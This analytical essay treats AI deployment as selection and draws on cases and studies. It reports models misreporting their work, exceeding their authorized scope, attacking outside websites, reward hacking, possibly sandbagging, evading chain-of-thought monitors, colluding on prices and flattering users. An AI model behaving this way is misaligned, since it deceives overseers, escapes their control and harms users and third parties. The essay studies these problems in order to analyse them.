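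Other disagreements are empirical, so clearer definitions will not settle them. They include whether more capable systems are harder to control, whether competition pushes buyers towards the same dangerous traits, how much deception developers' tests miss, and how easily self-copying agents could sustain themselves outside a laboratory. The evidence on control has shifted against Boudry's chess comparison. He has the stronger argument on blind selection for now, because the examples that both sides discuss are either systems that humans still select or simulations confined to a laboratory.

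None of this supports the claim that breeding keeps AI useful to people in general. Sugar beet and cannabis spread because people wanted what was in them, and neither side disputes that people can want things that harm them. This suggests that fitness can diverge from human benefit even while humans fully control reproduction. What happens then depends on which humans are choosing and what they get out of it.

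## Models their developers released or held back

Before buyers or users can choose between AI systems, the companies that trained them have tested many versions, released a few and dropped the rest. Developers also know their systems better than anyone downstream, so they are well placed to stop a harmful one from spreading. OpenAI did roughly that in September 2026, when it cancelled a model it had planned to release the following month.

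### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and to Codex, its tool for programmers. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model fell short of the company's standards for safety and alignment (how reliably a system does what its developers and users intend) in internal tests. Most of the public details come from one interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to the *Wall Street Journal*.

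Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two safety evaluations. The *Journal* didn't name the evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes gave users a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond its assigned task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe.

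These faults came with improvements. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the new model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs on its own and showed less "model laziness", OpenAI's name for stopping before a task is complete. Jain spoke of a trade-off, and told the *Journal* that it is still hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Some of what made the model more useful to its deployers probably also made it more dangerous. A customer who sets an agent to work overnight wants it to get past obstacles, but an agent trained to do so may treat a missing permission as another obstacle.

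OpenAI cancelled the release but kept the base model, the large network that further training turns into a finished product, so the lineage survived. It planned to find out what had caused the regression and to keep refining the base model. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, this work could shape later versions of GPT-6. In the Price equation, the cancellation counts as selection only if the unit is a single release. If the unit is the lineage, any gain in safety has to come from retraining, which falls under the transmission term. Retraining might remove the habit of misreporting, or only the examples that testers know how to find.

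Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Given the earlier plans, GPT-6.2 Astra may well descend from the shelved model's base. OpenAI also released the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the two models' capabilities and safety tests. According to the card, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

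OpenAI held back one model partly because it misreported its work, then released another that reports its work less fully than GPT-6 Astra does. The second fault may be much milder than the first, and measuring it against GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how either new model compares with the one OpenAI cancelled. The two decisions still illustrate how a release standard selects models. It removes the versions that fall below it but doesn't rank those that pass, so speed, price and persistence can decide among them.

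Customers can also shift the balance between acting and asking after release. When a user's intent is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may suggest a next step and wait for the user to agree, which is nearly the opposite of its cancelled predecessor's fault. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI's guide gives developers instructions for making the model keep working on reasonable, reversible assumptions. The model should still stop if the scope changes greatly, something blocks it or the user has to decide, and it should check before doing anything irreversible. The advice is sensible, and it also shows that customers want an agent that interrupts them less and that whoever writes the instructions can change when it stops to ask.

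### Competition and the standard for release

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI some money and embarrassed the company, since the news came a day before its annual developer conference. A longer delay would have harmed it more, because customers could have moved to a rival. Anthropic, one of its main competitors, had already changed its own rules to take account of rivals. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

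This is close to what Hendrycks predicted. The revision doesn't show that Anthropic released a model it thought unsafe, and a pledge that no company could realistically keep may have offered little protection. But Anthropic, which has made safety central to its public identity, wrote into its policy that its restraint would depend on its position in the race. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, called in September for the whole industry to slow development. They would have less reason to ask this of their rivals if their companies could slow down alone without losing ground.

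In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry cites the technology-policy analyst Will Rinehart as arguing that AI companies are in a race to the bottom that, surprisingly, leads to better alignment. Models score higher on alignment tests than they used to, and Rinehart thinks the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. An agent that ignores instructions is a bad product. Boudry calls this "domestication working as advertised".

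OpenAI's own marketing partly supports Rinehart. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents that model, which GPT-6.1 was meant to replace, as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI would be unlikely to advertise this if buyers didn't care about alignment. The announcement also reports a new test, which OpenAI built after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model tested without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in normal use, did so 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

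A fall from 48 percent to zero is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it and chose to publish the result. The test was modelled on a known accident, so it mainly shows whether OpenAI has fixed that kind of accident. Less than a month after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, the next model in the series was worse at staying within its authorized scope. If competition rewards alignment, the reward wasn't strong or steady enough to prevent that regression in training, although OpenAI caught it before launch.

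Rinehart's mechanism also works best for faults that paying customers notice. A company soon tires of an agent that lies to it about unfinished work, but it has less reason to care if the agent breaks into somebody else's computers to finish the job. Hugging Face was one of several outsiders affected over the summer. The Australian government and the United Nations later found that OpenAI's agents had used similar but less extensive methods on their websites. These victims weren't customers, so they couldn't punish OpenAI by cancelling a subscription and had to rely on publicity and the law. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June, and a Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue agents for the same week. That scrutiny may have contributed as much to the cancellation as competition for customers did, and Jain said nothing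 that would distinguish the two explanations.

### Harris's model of AIs that design their successors

So far, human engineers have produced variants of AI models and human managers have chosen among them. Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, asks what happens once AI systems produce the variants and humans only choose. The question is becoming practical because GPT-6.2 Astra is the first externally released model to meet OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement capability.

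An AI designing its successor could change almost everything at once, so Harris replaces the small, reversible mutations of biological models with a branching tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the programs it might design, each with a probability. No program appears twice. The supply of new ones is practically endless, because the number of possible programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits, though nearly all of them would crash or do nothing.

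In each round, humans decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants, and this amount is the program's fitness. The program's own design probabilities then determine what those descendants are. Humans can control this second step only by refusing to run the results.

A program can do well in one round and leave a poor line of descent, so Harris follows whole lineages. Start with one unit of a program and let Z(s) be the total quantity of its descendants after s rounds. Its lineage exponent is

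**g = lim Z(s)^(1/s), as s grows without limit**

which is the long-run growth factor per round, when that limit exists. Suppose, to invent a case, that program X has a fitness of 3 but designs successors whose fitness is only 1. Program Y has a fitness of 2, and so do all its successors. X leads by 3 to 2 after one round. After five rounds Y leads by 32 to 3, because its exponent is 2 and X's is 1. By this measure GPT-6.1 Astra could still turn out to be very fit. A model with no customers can have a flourishing lineage if its developer keeps spending computing on its descendants.

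An ancestor's lineage contains the lineages of all its descendants, so no descendant can have a higher exponent than its ancestor. Any branch with a lower exponent than the first program eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population, even if it does well for a while.

None of this guarantees that fitness will rise. If each program designs only one successor, and each successor is slightly worse than its parent, fitness can fall to zero no matter what humans reward. Harris therefore adds a condition he calls η-locking, under which every program must have a fixed probability η, above zero, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and can only produce further copies like itself. Locked copies therefore preserve the fitness a lineage has already reached.

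If η-locking holds and fitness has a finite upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest value that the lineage can reach or approach, and almost every program ends up close to that value. This happens because, for any level slightly below that value, some program in the tree exceeds the level, and its locked copies grow at a rate above that level in every round. The rest of the population falls behind because unlocked programs above the level lose at least a share η of their offspring to the locked lines each round. A weaker condition, in which every program has a chance η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, allows average fitness to keep rising and falling indefinitely.

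High fitness does not guarantee high benefit to humans. Harris assumes that a program's fitness predicts its utility to humans only on average. If that average is bounded and changes continuously with fitness, expected utility settles at its value for the highest fitness, whether good or bad. This result fails if a single program could do unlimited harm, because nearly all programs could be close to maximum fitness while a rare disastrous one drove expected utility down without limit. A developer comparing average test scores before a release would miss this risk.

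### When misleading the evaluator pays

Harris then splits fitness into two parts, one that a program earns through genuine capability and one that it earns by deceiving its evaluators:

**f = f_C + f_D**

He assumes that capability and deception are independent, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. With locking and bounded fitness, total fitness converges to its maximum. This requires both parts to reach their maximums, so the population ends up with the greatest reachable capability and the deception that adds most to fitness.

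In an invented example, an evaluator gives out computing power in proportion to score. Program A has a merit of 8 and reports its work honestly. Program B has a merit of 6 but gains 3 points by misleading the evaluator. Program C, which appears later, has A's merit and misleads the evaluator as B does.

| Program | Merit | Gain from misleading | Score | Growth over ten rounds, relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
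| A | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1.0 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3.2 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 11 | 24.2 |

Suppose at first that only A and B exist, in equal numbers. In each round B grows by a factor of 9/8 relative to A. After ten rounds there are about 3.2 times as many B as A, since (9/8)^10 is about 3.2, and B makes up 76 percent of the population. The evaluator records steady progress as the average score rises from 8.5 to about 8.8, even though average merit drops from 7 to about 6.5.

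C grows faster than either of the others. Once it takes over, average merit returns to 8, but the evaluator believes it is 11. Harris writes in his discussion that selection for the sum leads to suboptimal utility, though in the strict version of his model capability still reaches its maximum. People lose while B is ahead, or because the deception itself does damage, or because effort spent on misleading evaluators takes away from real work. His assumption of independence rules out the last of these. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that this assumption is too simple, since the model's persistence and its disregard for limits seem to have grown together.

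All of this depends on deception being rewarded. If the evaluator caught a little more than one in nine of B's copies each round and gave them nothing, A would grow faster than B. Under the theorem, selection favors whichever deception strategy is rewarded most, and that could be honesty. Boudry's point about retraining deceptive models is therefore compatible with Harris's result if testers catch enough of the deception.

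GPT-6.2 Astra reportedly showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing that it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers. These findings mean that OpenAI's tests now give weaker evidence about how the model behaves at other times, though neither shows that OpenAI selected for concealment. Mowshowitz reads similar alignment scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects evaluations to grow more misleading over time. His suspicion is reasonable, but OpenAI would find it hard to refute with any score it could publish.

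### Objective tests and cheating

Harris proposes that humans award computing power to programs according to their performance on a well-defined task, with no human judgment involved. A program would then gain nothing by charming or misleading its evaluators. He claims only that this would remove the pressure to deceive people, not that it would make programs honest in every way. They could still exploit flaws in the test, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

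METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, ran into the difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR scores these tasks largely by automatic checks, so they come close to what Harris has in mind. But in its June 2026 post, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

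A spread of more than twenty to one is far too wide to use for selection. At 11.3 hours the model would fall behind Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had put at about 12 hours, and at 270 hours it would be far ahead. The automatic checks couldn't settle which figure to use. Somebody had to decide what counted as cheating and whether a cheated run was a failure, which brings human judgment back into the procedure. Counting every cheated run as a success rewards cheating, while disqualifying the runs in which evaluators notice cheating rewards programs that cheat without being noticed, which is the deception Harris hoped to remove.

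His remedy can still help when people can specify the result completely and check it easily. For example, a computer can verify a formal mathematical proof, and how sincere the prover sounds doesn't affect the result. Scheduling hospital appointments and handling customer complaints have no such check, and many systems that affect the public do this kind of work.

Even an exact test needs protection from the systems it evaluates. In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI warns that a model helping with AI research could alter evaluation code or results, or mislead researchers about experiments. These actions might look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm. This can't happen in Harris's model, because only humans set fitness. A program that could change its own score would control both halves of the process, while the people allocating computing might still believe they were in charge.

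Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out much else. Its programs don't communicate, form coalitions or adjust their designs to what humans do. They can't merge code from two lineages or reuse part of an earlier system, though engineers routinely do both. The convergence results concern the very long run and don't give the number of rounds needed, so they can't be used to predict what will happen over the next few product releases.

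The model's most important omission for release decisions is that its evaluators never adapt, as real ones do. OpenAI wrote a new test after the attack on Hugging Face, and a developer who finds one misleading report can search for others like it. Adaptation could turn B's 3-point gain into a loss. It could also start an arms race in which each improved test leaves behind the AI systems it fails to catch. The outcome depends on how fast the testers learn compared with the systems they test, and the model doesn't include either rate.

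Testers may disagree about a model's capabilities. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capabilities showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, whereas Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognized some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. Alternatively, the two groups may have measured different skills. A developer has to decide whether to release a model before anyone has settled which explanation is right.

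## Pricing software chosen by sellers and paid for by buyers

Once a developer has released a system, its customers decide how far it spreads, and the customers for pricing software are sellers. A petrol station, landlord or online shop gives the program data on its costs, past sales and rivals' prices, and the program recommends a price or sets one directly. The seller keeps a program that raises profits, and has little reason to care whether it does so by cutting waste or by getting more money out of the same buyers.

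### Margins at German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software that learns from data became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines how the software affected the stations' margins.

No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from how prices moved. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather (summarized in Clark and Ershov, 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*). They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest breaks in at least two of these four measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified. Most of the breaks came in the summer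 of 2017, which fits the software's arrival.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from the rest in ways that also affect margins. The researchers therefore relied on decisions at brand headquarters, which may subsidize new technology for all of a brand's stations. They couldn't observe those decisions either, so they used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy. This method works only if the brand's push affects a station's margin through the software alone, which might not be true if the brand also introduced a new loyalty card in the same month.

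Adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent, but only at stations with local rivals. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. They were then almost 40 percent higher than in markets where none did. On a margin of 10 cents a litre, that would add about 4 cents to the price. An earlier working paper by Assad reported lower figures, 9 percent for stations with rivals and 28 percent for pairs of stations that both adopted, so the pattern is more certain than the size of the effect.

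Stations without rivals provide the most useful comparison. If the software mainly helped by forecasting demand or tracking oil prices, they should have gained from it too. Clark and Ershov also report that where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station that expects its rivals to match a cut immediately has little reason to make one. These findings don't prove that anyone broke the law, and the two economists say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any fuel brand or software company.

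The software's value to a station depends on what its neighbours have bought. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because a trait's fitness depends on how common it is. A town's prices may stay competitive even when most of its stations use the software, then rise when the last one adopts it.

### Programs that learn not to undercut each other

Two rival sellers both profit if prices stay high, but each can profit more for a while by undercutting the other. Human cartels discourage this by agreeing on a price and punishing members who cheat. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs can arrive at a similar arrangement without any agreement.

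They simulated a market with two firms, each of which left its pricing to a program using Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with an estimated value for every price it could charge in every situation. Here a situation was the pair of prices that the firms had charged in the previous round. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 situations and 3,375 entries in the table. After each round the program updates one entry:

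**new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]**

In this formula, s is the situation, a is the price charged, π is the profit it earned and s′ is the next situation. The last term is the value of the best price in s′. The learning rate α sets how far one result shifts the estimate, and δ, which was 0.95, sets how much future profit counts compared with present profit. At first the programs chose prices at random, and they experimented less over time.

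Suppose both firms charge a high price and one firm's program tries a lower one. That firm gains customers for a round. If the rival then cuts its own price, both firms do poorly for the next few rounds, and the formula lowers the table entry for undercutting to reflect those results. The program comes to rate undercutting as a bad move, even though its programmers gave it no information about cartels or retaliation.

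The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. They measured profits on a scale from 0, what firms earn when each maximizes its profit in the current round alone, to 1, what a monopolist earns. The programs averaged between 0.70 and 0.90. A price cut set off a limited period of punishment, after which prices gradually returned to their old level.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether prices were high because the programs had failed to learn how to compete. They made punishment impossible by preventing the programs from remembering past prices, and profits stayed close to the competitive level. They made punishment pointless by setting δ to 0.35, so that future profits counted for little, and the score fell to 0.16, much of which could be an effect of rounding prices to the 15 permitted values. The programs could evidently compete when they had no better option.

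The programs in the demonstration learned too slowly for practical use. With middling settings they took about 850,000 rounds to settle, and a shop can't lose money on random prices for that long. Language models avoid this problem because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put agents built on GPT-4 into nearly the same market for 300 rounds at a time. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions, in everyday language, were to maximize long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a machine, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

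The researchers compared two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. One repeated that profit came first, and the other pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits near a monopolist's. Agents with the first version answered yes all 20 times they were asked whether undercutting sells more, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the difference.

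In February 2026 the team repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. With a production cost of 1, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. The agents charged 1.79 on average, 22 percent above the competitive price. Their profits come to about 0.43 on the scale that Calvano and colleagues used. That is well below the profits of the Q-learning programs, but the agents reached it in a few hundred rounds.

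To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound earlier GPT-4 runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised its next price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Avoiding price wars therefore explains part of the result, though probably a modest part, since only 239 of some 88,000 sentences in the original notes mentioned one. *Institutional AI*, a 2026 paper on governing such agents, describes a related experiment in which firms run by language models chose quantities and divided the products among themselves, again without communicating. The paper also cites work in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, so using these agents may not protect buyers.

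A seller who wants to avoid all this can't rely on the software's answers. In ChatGPT, GPT-4 responded to the researchers that it would not help a user collude. The researchers had chosen GPT-4 after testing five models, each as the only seller in a market. It was the only one that found the most profitable price in every run. Two of three runs with Anthropic's Claude 2.1 ended early because the model kept refusing to give advice that might take advantage of consumers. A seller would probably also have chosen GPT-4, so Claude's refusals would not have protected any consumers.

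However, selection among sellers can favor instructions that lead to lower prices. When Fish and colleagues set the two versions of the instructions against each other, both agents still charged more than the competitive price, but the one told about undercutting earned more than its rival. A seller that copies more profitable rivals would therefore move towards the version with lower prices. A software company that supplies both sellers has the opposite incentive, because its customers earn more in total if they all use the version that keeps prices highest.

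### Buyers' losses, sellers' gains and efficiency

A higher price does not by itself reduce total benefit, because the seller receives the extra money the buyer pays. The demand formula in these experiments can be used to calculate how much benefit moves from buyers to sellers and how much is lost to both. The table compares a round in which both firms charge the competitive price with one in which both charge 1.79. Buyers' gain is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay.

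| | Both charge 1.47 | Both charge 1.79 |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 94 | 82 |
| Buyers' gain | 71.5 | 43.2 |
| Firms' combined profit | 44.6 | 65.0 |
| Total | 116.1 | 108.2 |

Buyers lose about 28, and the firms gain about 20 of that. The other 8 is lost because some people stop buying goods that are worth more to them than they cost to make. (Profits in the actual GPT-5.2 runs were lower, at about 27 per firm, presumably because the two firms' prices often differed.) Total benefit falls while the software becomes more useful to the firms that deploy it.

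Pricing software can also save money. It can lower prices at quiet times, reduce the stock a shop throws away, and help a landlord fill an empty flat sooner. Clark and Ershov accept that algorithms help companies use more information and set prices more efficiently, and they note that software could, in theory, strengthen competition. In the table, a 10 percent saving in production costs would restore the total. But buyers would still be 28 worse off unless the firms passed the saving on, and firms have less reason to do so once they have stopped undercutting each other.

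Whether the software is harmful overall depends on the size of both effects in a particular market, and on whether a dollar lost by a tenant counts the same as a dollar gained by a landlord. The German results suggest that, in towns where every station adopted the software, the harm to drivers from softer competition outweighed any savings. They are weak evidence about airlines or supermarkets.

### RealPage and the new state laws

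The law can change which software is profitable. The main test so far has been RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The news organization ProPublica investigated it in 2022, and renters soon began to sue. According to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026), the class actions accused RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators of using the software to raise rents together. The US Department of Justice brought its own case over landlords' confidential data.

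Renters can normally punish an expensive landlord by moving, but this works less well if other nearby landlords get rent recommendations from the same program. North Carolina's attorney general claimed that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026. According to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*, the company must stop using confidential information to help landlords set rents, but it did not have to admit wrongdoing. In October another federal judge gave final approval to the renters' settlements, which total $359,925,000 before legal fees and other costs. They cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025.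 The defendants deny the allegations, and the renters' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), said when they announced the deal that the court had not decided who was right.

The money comes to about $1 million per landlord per year if divided evenly among the roughly 50 landlords first sued and over the seven years covered. Whether that is enough to deter them depends on how much extra rent the software brought in, which no court has established. The Justice Department's settlement may matter more. It leaves RealPage in business but changes what its software may do, so it acts on the transmission term of the Price equation, whereas a fine reduces fitness.

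Several states have gone further:

- New York has barred landlords from using algorithms to set rents since 15 December 2025. Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) describes this as the first such state law and notes that businesses were already challenging New York's pricing rules in court.
- California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to every industry. It prohibits the use of a shared pricing algorithm that draws on competitors' data as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it also prohibits coercing anyone to adopt the recommended price.
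- Connecticut banned rent-setting software that relies on nonpublic competitor data from the same day. A company that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Connecticut passes state antitrust statute* (2026).
- New Jersey passed a law against coordinated rent-setting in July 2026, which takes effect in July 2027.

Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* also lists newer state rules on prices based on a shopper's personal data, which are a different problem.

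These laws apply more readily to RealPage than to the petrol stations or the experiments. Three of them cover only housing. California's law extends beyond housing but requires an agreement or coercion, and two sellers who separately buy software and read each other's posted prices may not have agreed to anything or coerced anyone. The German government required petrol stations to disclose their prices publicly, which also lets software track every rival. Clark and Ershov point out that most countries' competition laws don't prohibit a company from independently adopting pricing software. They suggest that regulators test algorithms in simulated markets and flag any that punish a rival's price cut. For language models, such a test would have to include the seller's instructions, since changing one sentence was enough to change prices.

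People chose the software in all these markets and could still get rid of it. Greystar, one of the largest American landlords, agreed to stop using RealPage to set rents as part of a $7 million settlement with several states. These cases are therefore consistent with the premise that AI systems spread only when people deploy them. However, the premise that people deploy what serves them holds only for the sellers. Renters needed about four years of litigation to influence a decision that each landlord could have made alone.

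## GPT-4o and selection by user approval

Tenants have almost no say in which pricing software a landlord buys. Chatbot users have much more influence, since they read the replies, can rate each one, and can quickly switch to a rival. They are also the people most affected by the chatbot's advice. If users' approval is ever a good guide to what benefits them, it should be here. GPT-4o, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in May 2024, is a well-documented test case. OpenAI trained one version of it partly on users' approval, then withdrew that version within days because it flattered people. When the company later tried to retire GPT-4o altogether, some users protested until OpenAI restored it.

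### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, is the fullest account of the update. To turn a trained network into a chatbot, OpenAI first fine-tunes it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes replies similar to the high-scoring ones more likely. Some signals measure whether a reply is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. Training therefore selects among replies before anyone chooses among finished models.

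For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The update also included several other changes, involving fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

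OpenAI then reviewed the finished model. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI's release process included no specific test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk and the company's published rules for its models discourage such behavior. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the positive evaluation and A/B test results and decided to launch the model.

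The A/B test was unlikely to catch the fault. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between paired replies, and how people use the model. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up, so a good result may have shown mainly that the training had worked. A company that uses the same measure to select a model and to test it will have trouble finding that measure's flaws.

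The update reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Complaints soon followed. OpenAI itself said the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model fell short. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

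Users liked the model in a test but objected to it a few days later. This may be partly because a thumbs-up reflects how a reply felt to the person it flattered. Once the model was public, people could also read its replies to others, where flattery is much easier to recognize.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Three days later, it said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.

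This supports the optimistic argument. People noticed a harmful model and its developer withdrew it in less than a week, apparently without a regulator's help. But the fault was unusually easy to see, and the version OpenAI restored had problems too. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, points out that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some people's delusions for a while before the update.

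### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users objected strongly, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), some people had grown attached to GPT-4o, which had a reputation for trying to please. Subscribers told OpenAI they needed more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

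On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February. Its reasons were that newer models now had the qualities people had missed and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

That percentage probably understates the attachment. If it counts everyone who uses ChatGPT, it includes people on free accounts, who couldn't select the model. Suppose that one user in twenty subscribed. Then 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice. A small percentage can also be a large crowd, since a thousandth of 500 million people is half a million. (The daily number would be lower, because not everyone who uses ChatGPT in a week uses it every day.)

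Some users were trying to recreate GPT-4o before it disappeared, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI kept selling access to the model through its API, which lets outside programmers build products on its models, so GPT-4o could still reach users after February.

GPT-4o's influence on its successors may matter more than these leftovers. OpenAI says the protest directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which it gave a better personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. So a subset of paying users changed the models that everyone else got, and later models kept some of the traits GPT-4o's admirers liked even though GPT-4o itself was removed from ChatGPT.

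OpenAI made each of these decisions itself, on different evidence each time. It launched the flattering April update because testers' clicks were favourable, and withdrew it because of what happened after its public release, including complaints. It removed GPT-4o in August when it had a newer model to offer, brought it back because subscribers objected to losing a model they liked partly for its manner, and retired it once usage was low. Public complaints show a developer what people feel strongly about, but people can object as strongly to losing something bad for them as to being given it.

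Users' attachment to GPT-4o kept it in ChatGPT for about six months after OpenAI first removed it. This increased the model's fitness, but only to a limited extent, because OpenAI eventually removed it anyway. Whether the delay hurt anyone depends on what the model was doing for the people who wanted it.

### Advice from a model that agrees

Researchers had already warned about training on user approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate those users. When only 2 percent of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with the rest, so average behavior across all users could have looked fine. OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that GPT-4o targeted particular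 users, but the April update showed that training on approval could also distort a commercial model's behavior.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiments on human users since then. On average, the 11 language models tested endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than humans did. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask if they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time.

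The models tested included a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, several months before the update that caused the uproar (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper). The rollback therefore removed an extreme case of a behavior that was already common across the industry. The team ran its tests between March and August 2025, and developers have since replaced many of these models, so the rates may be different now.

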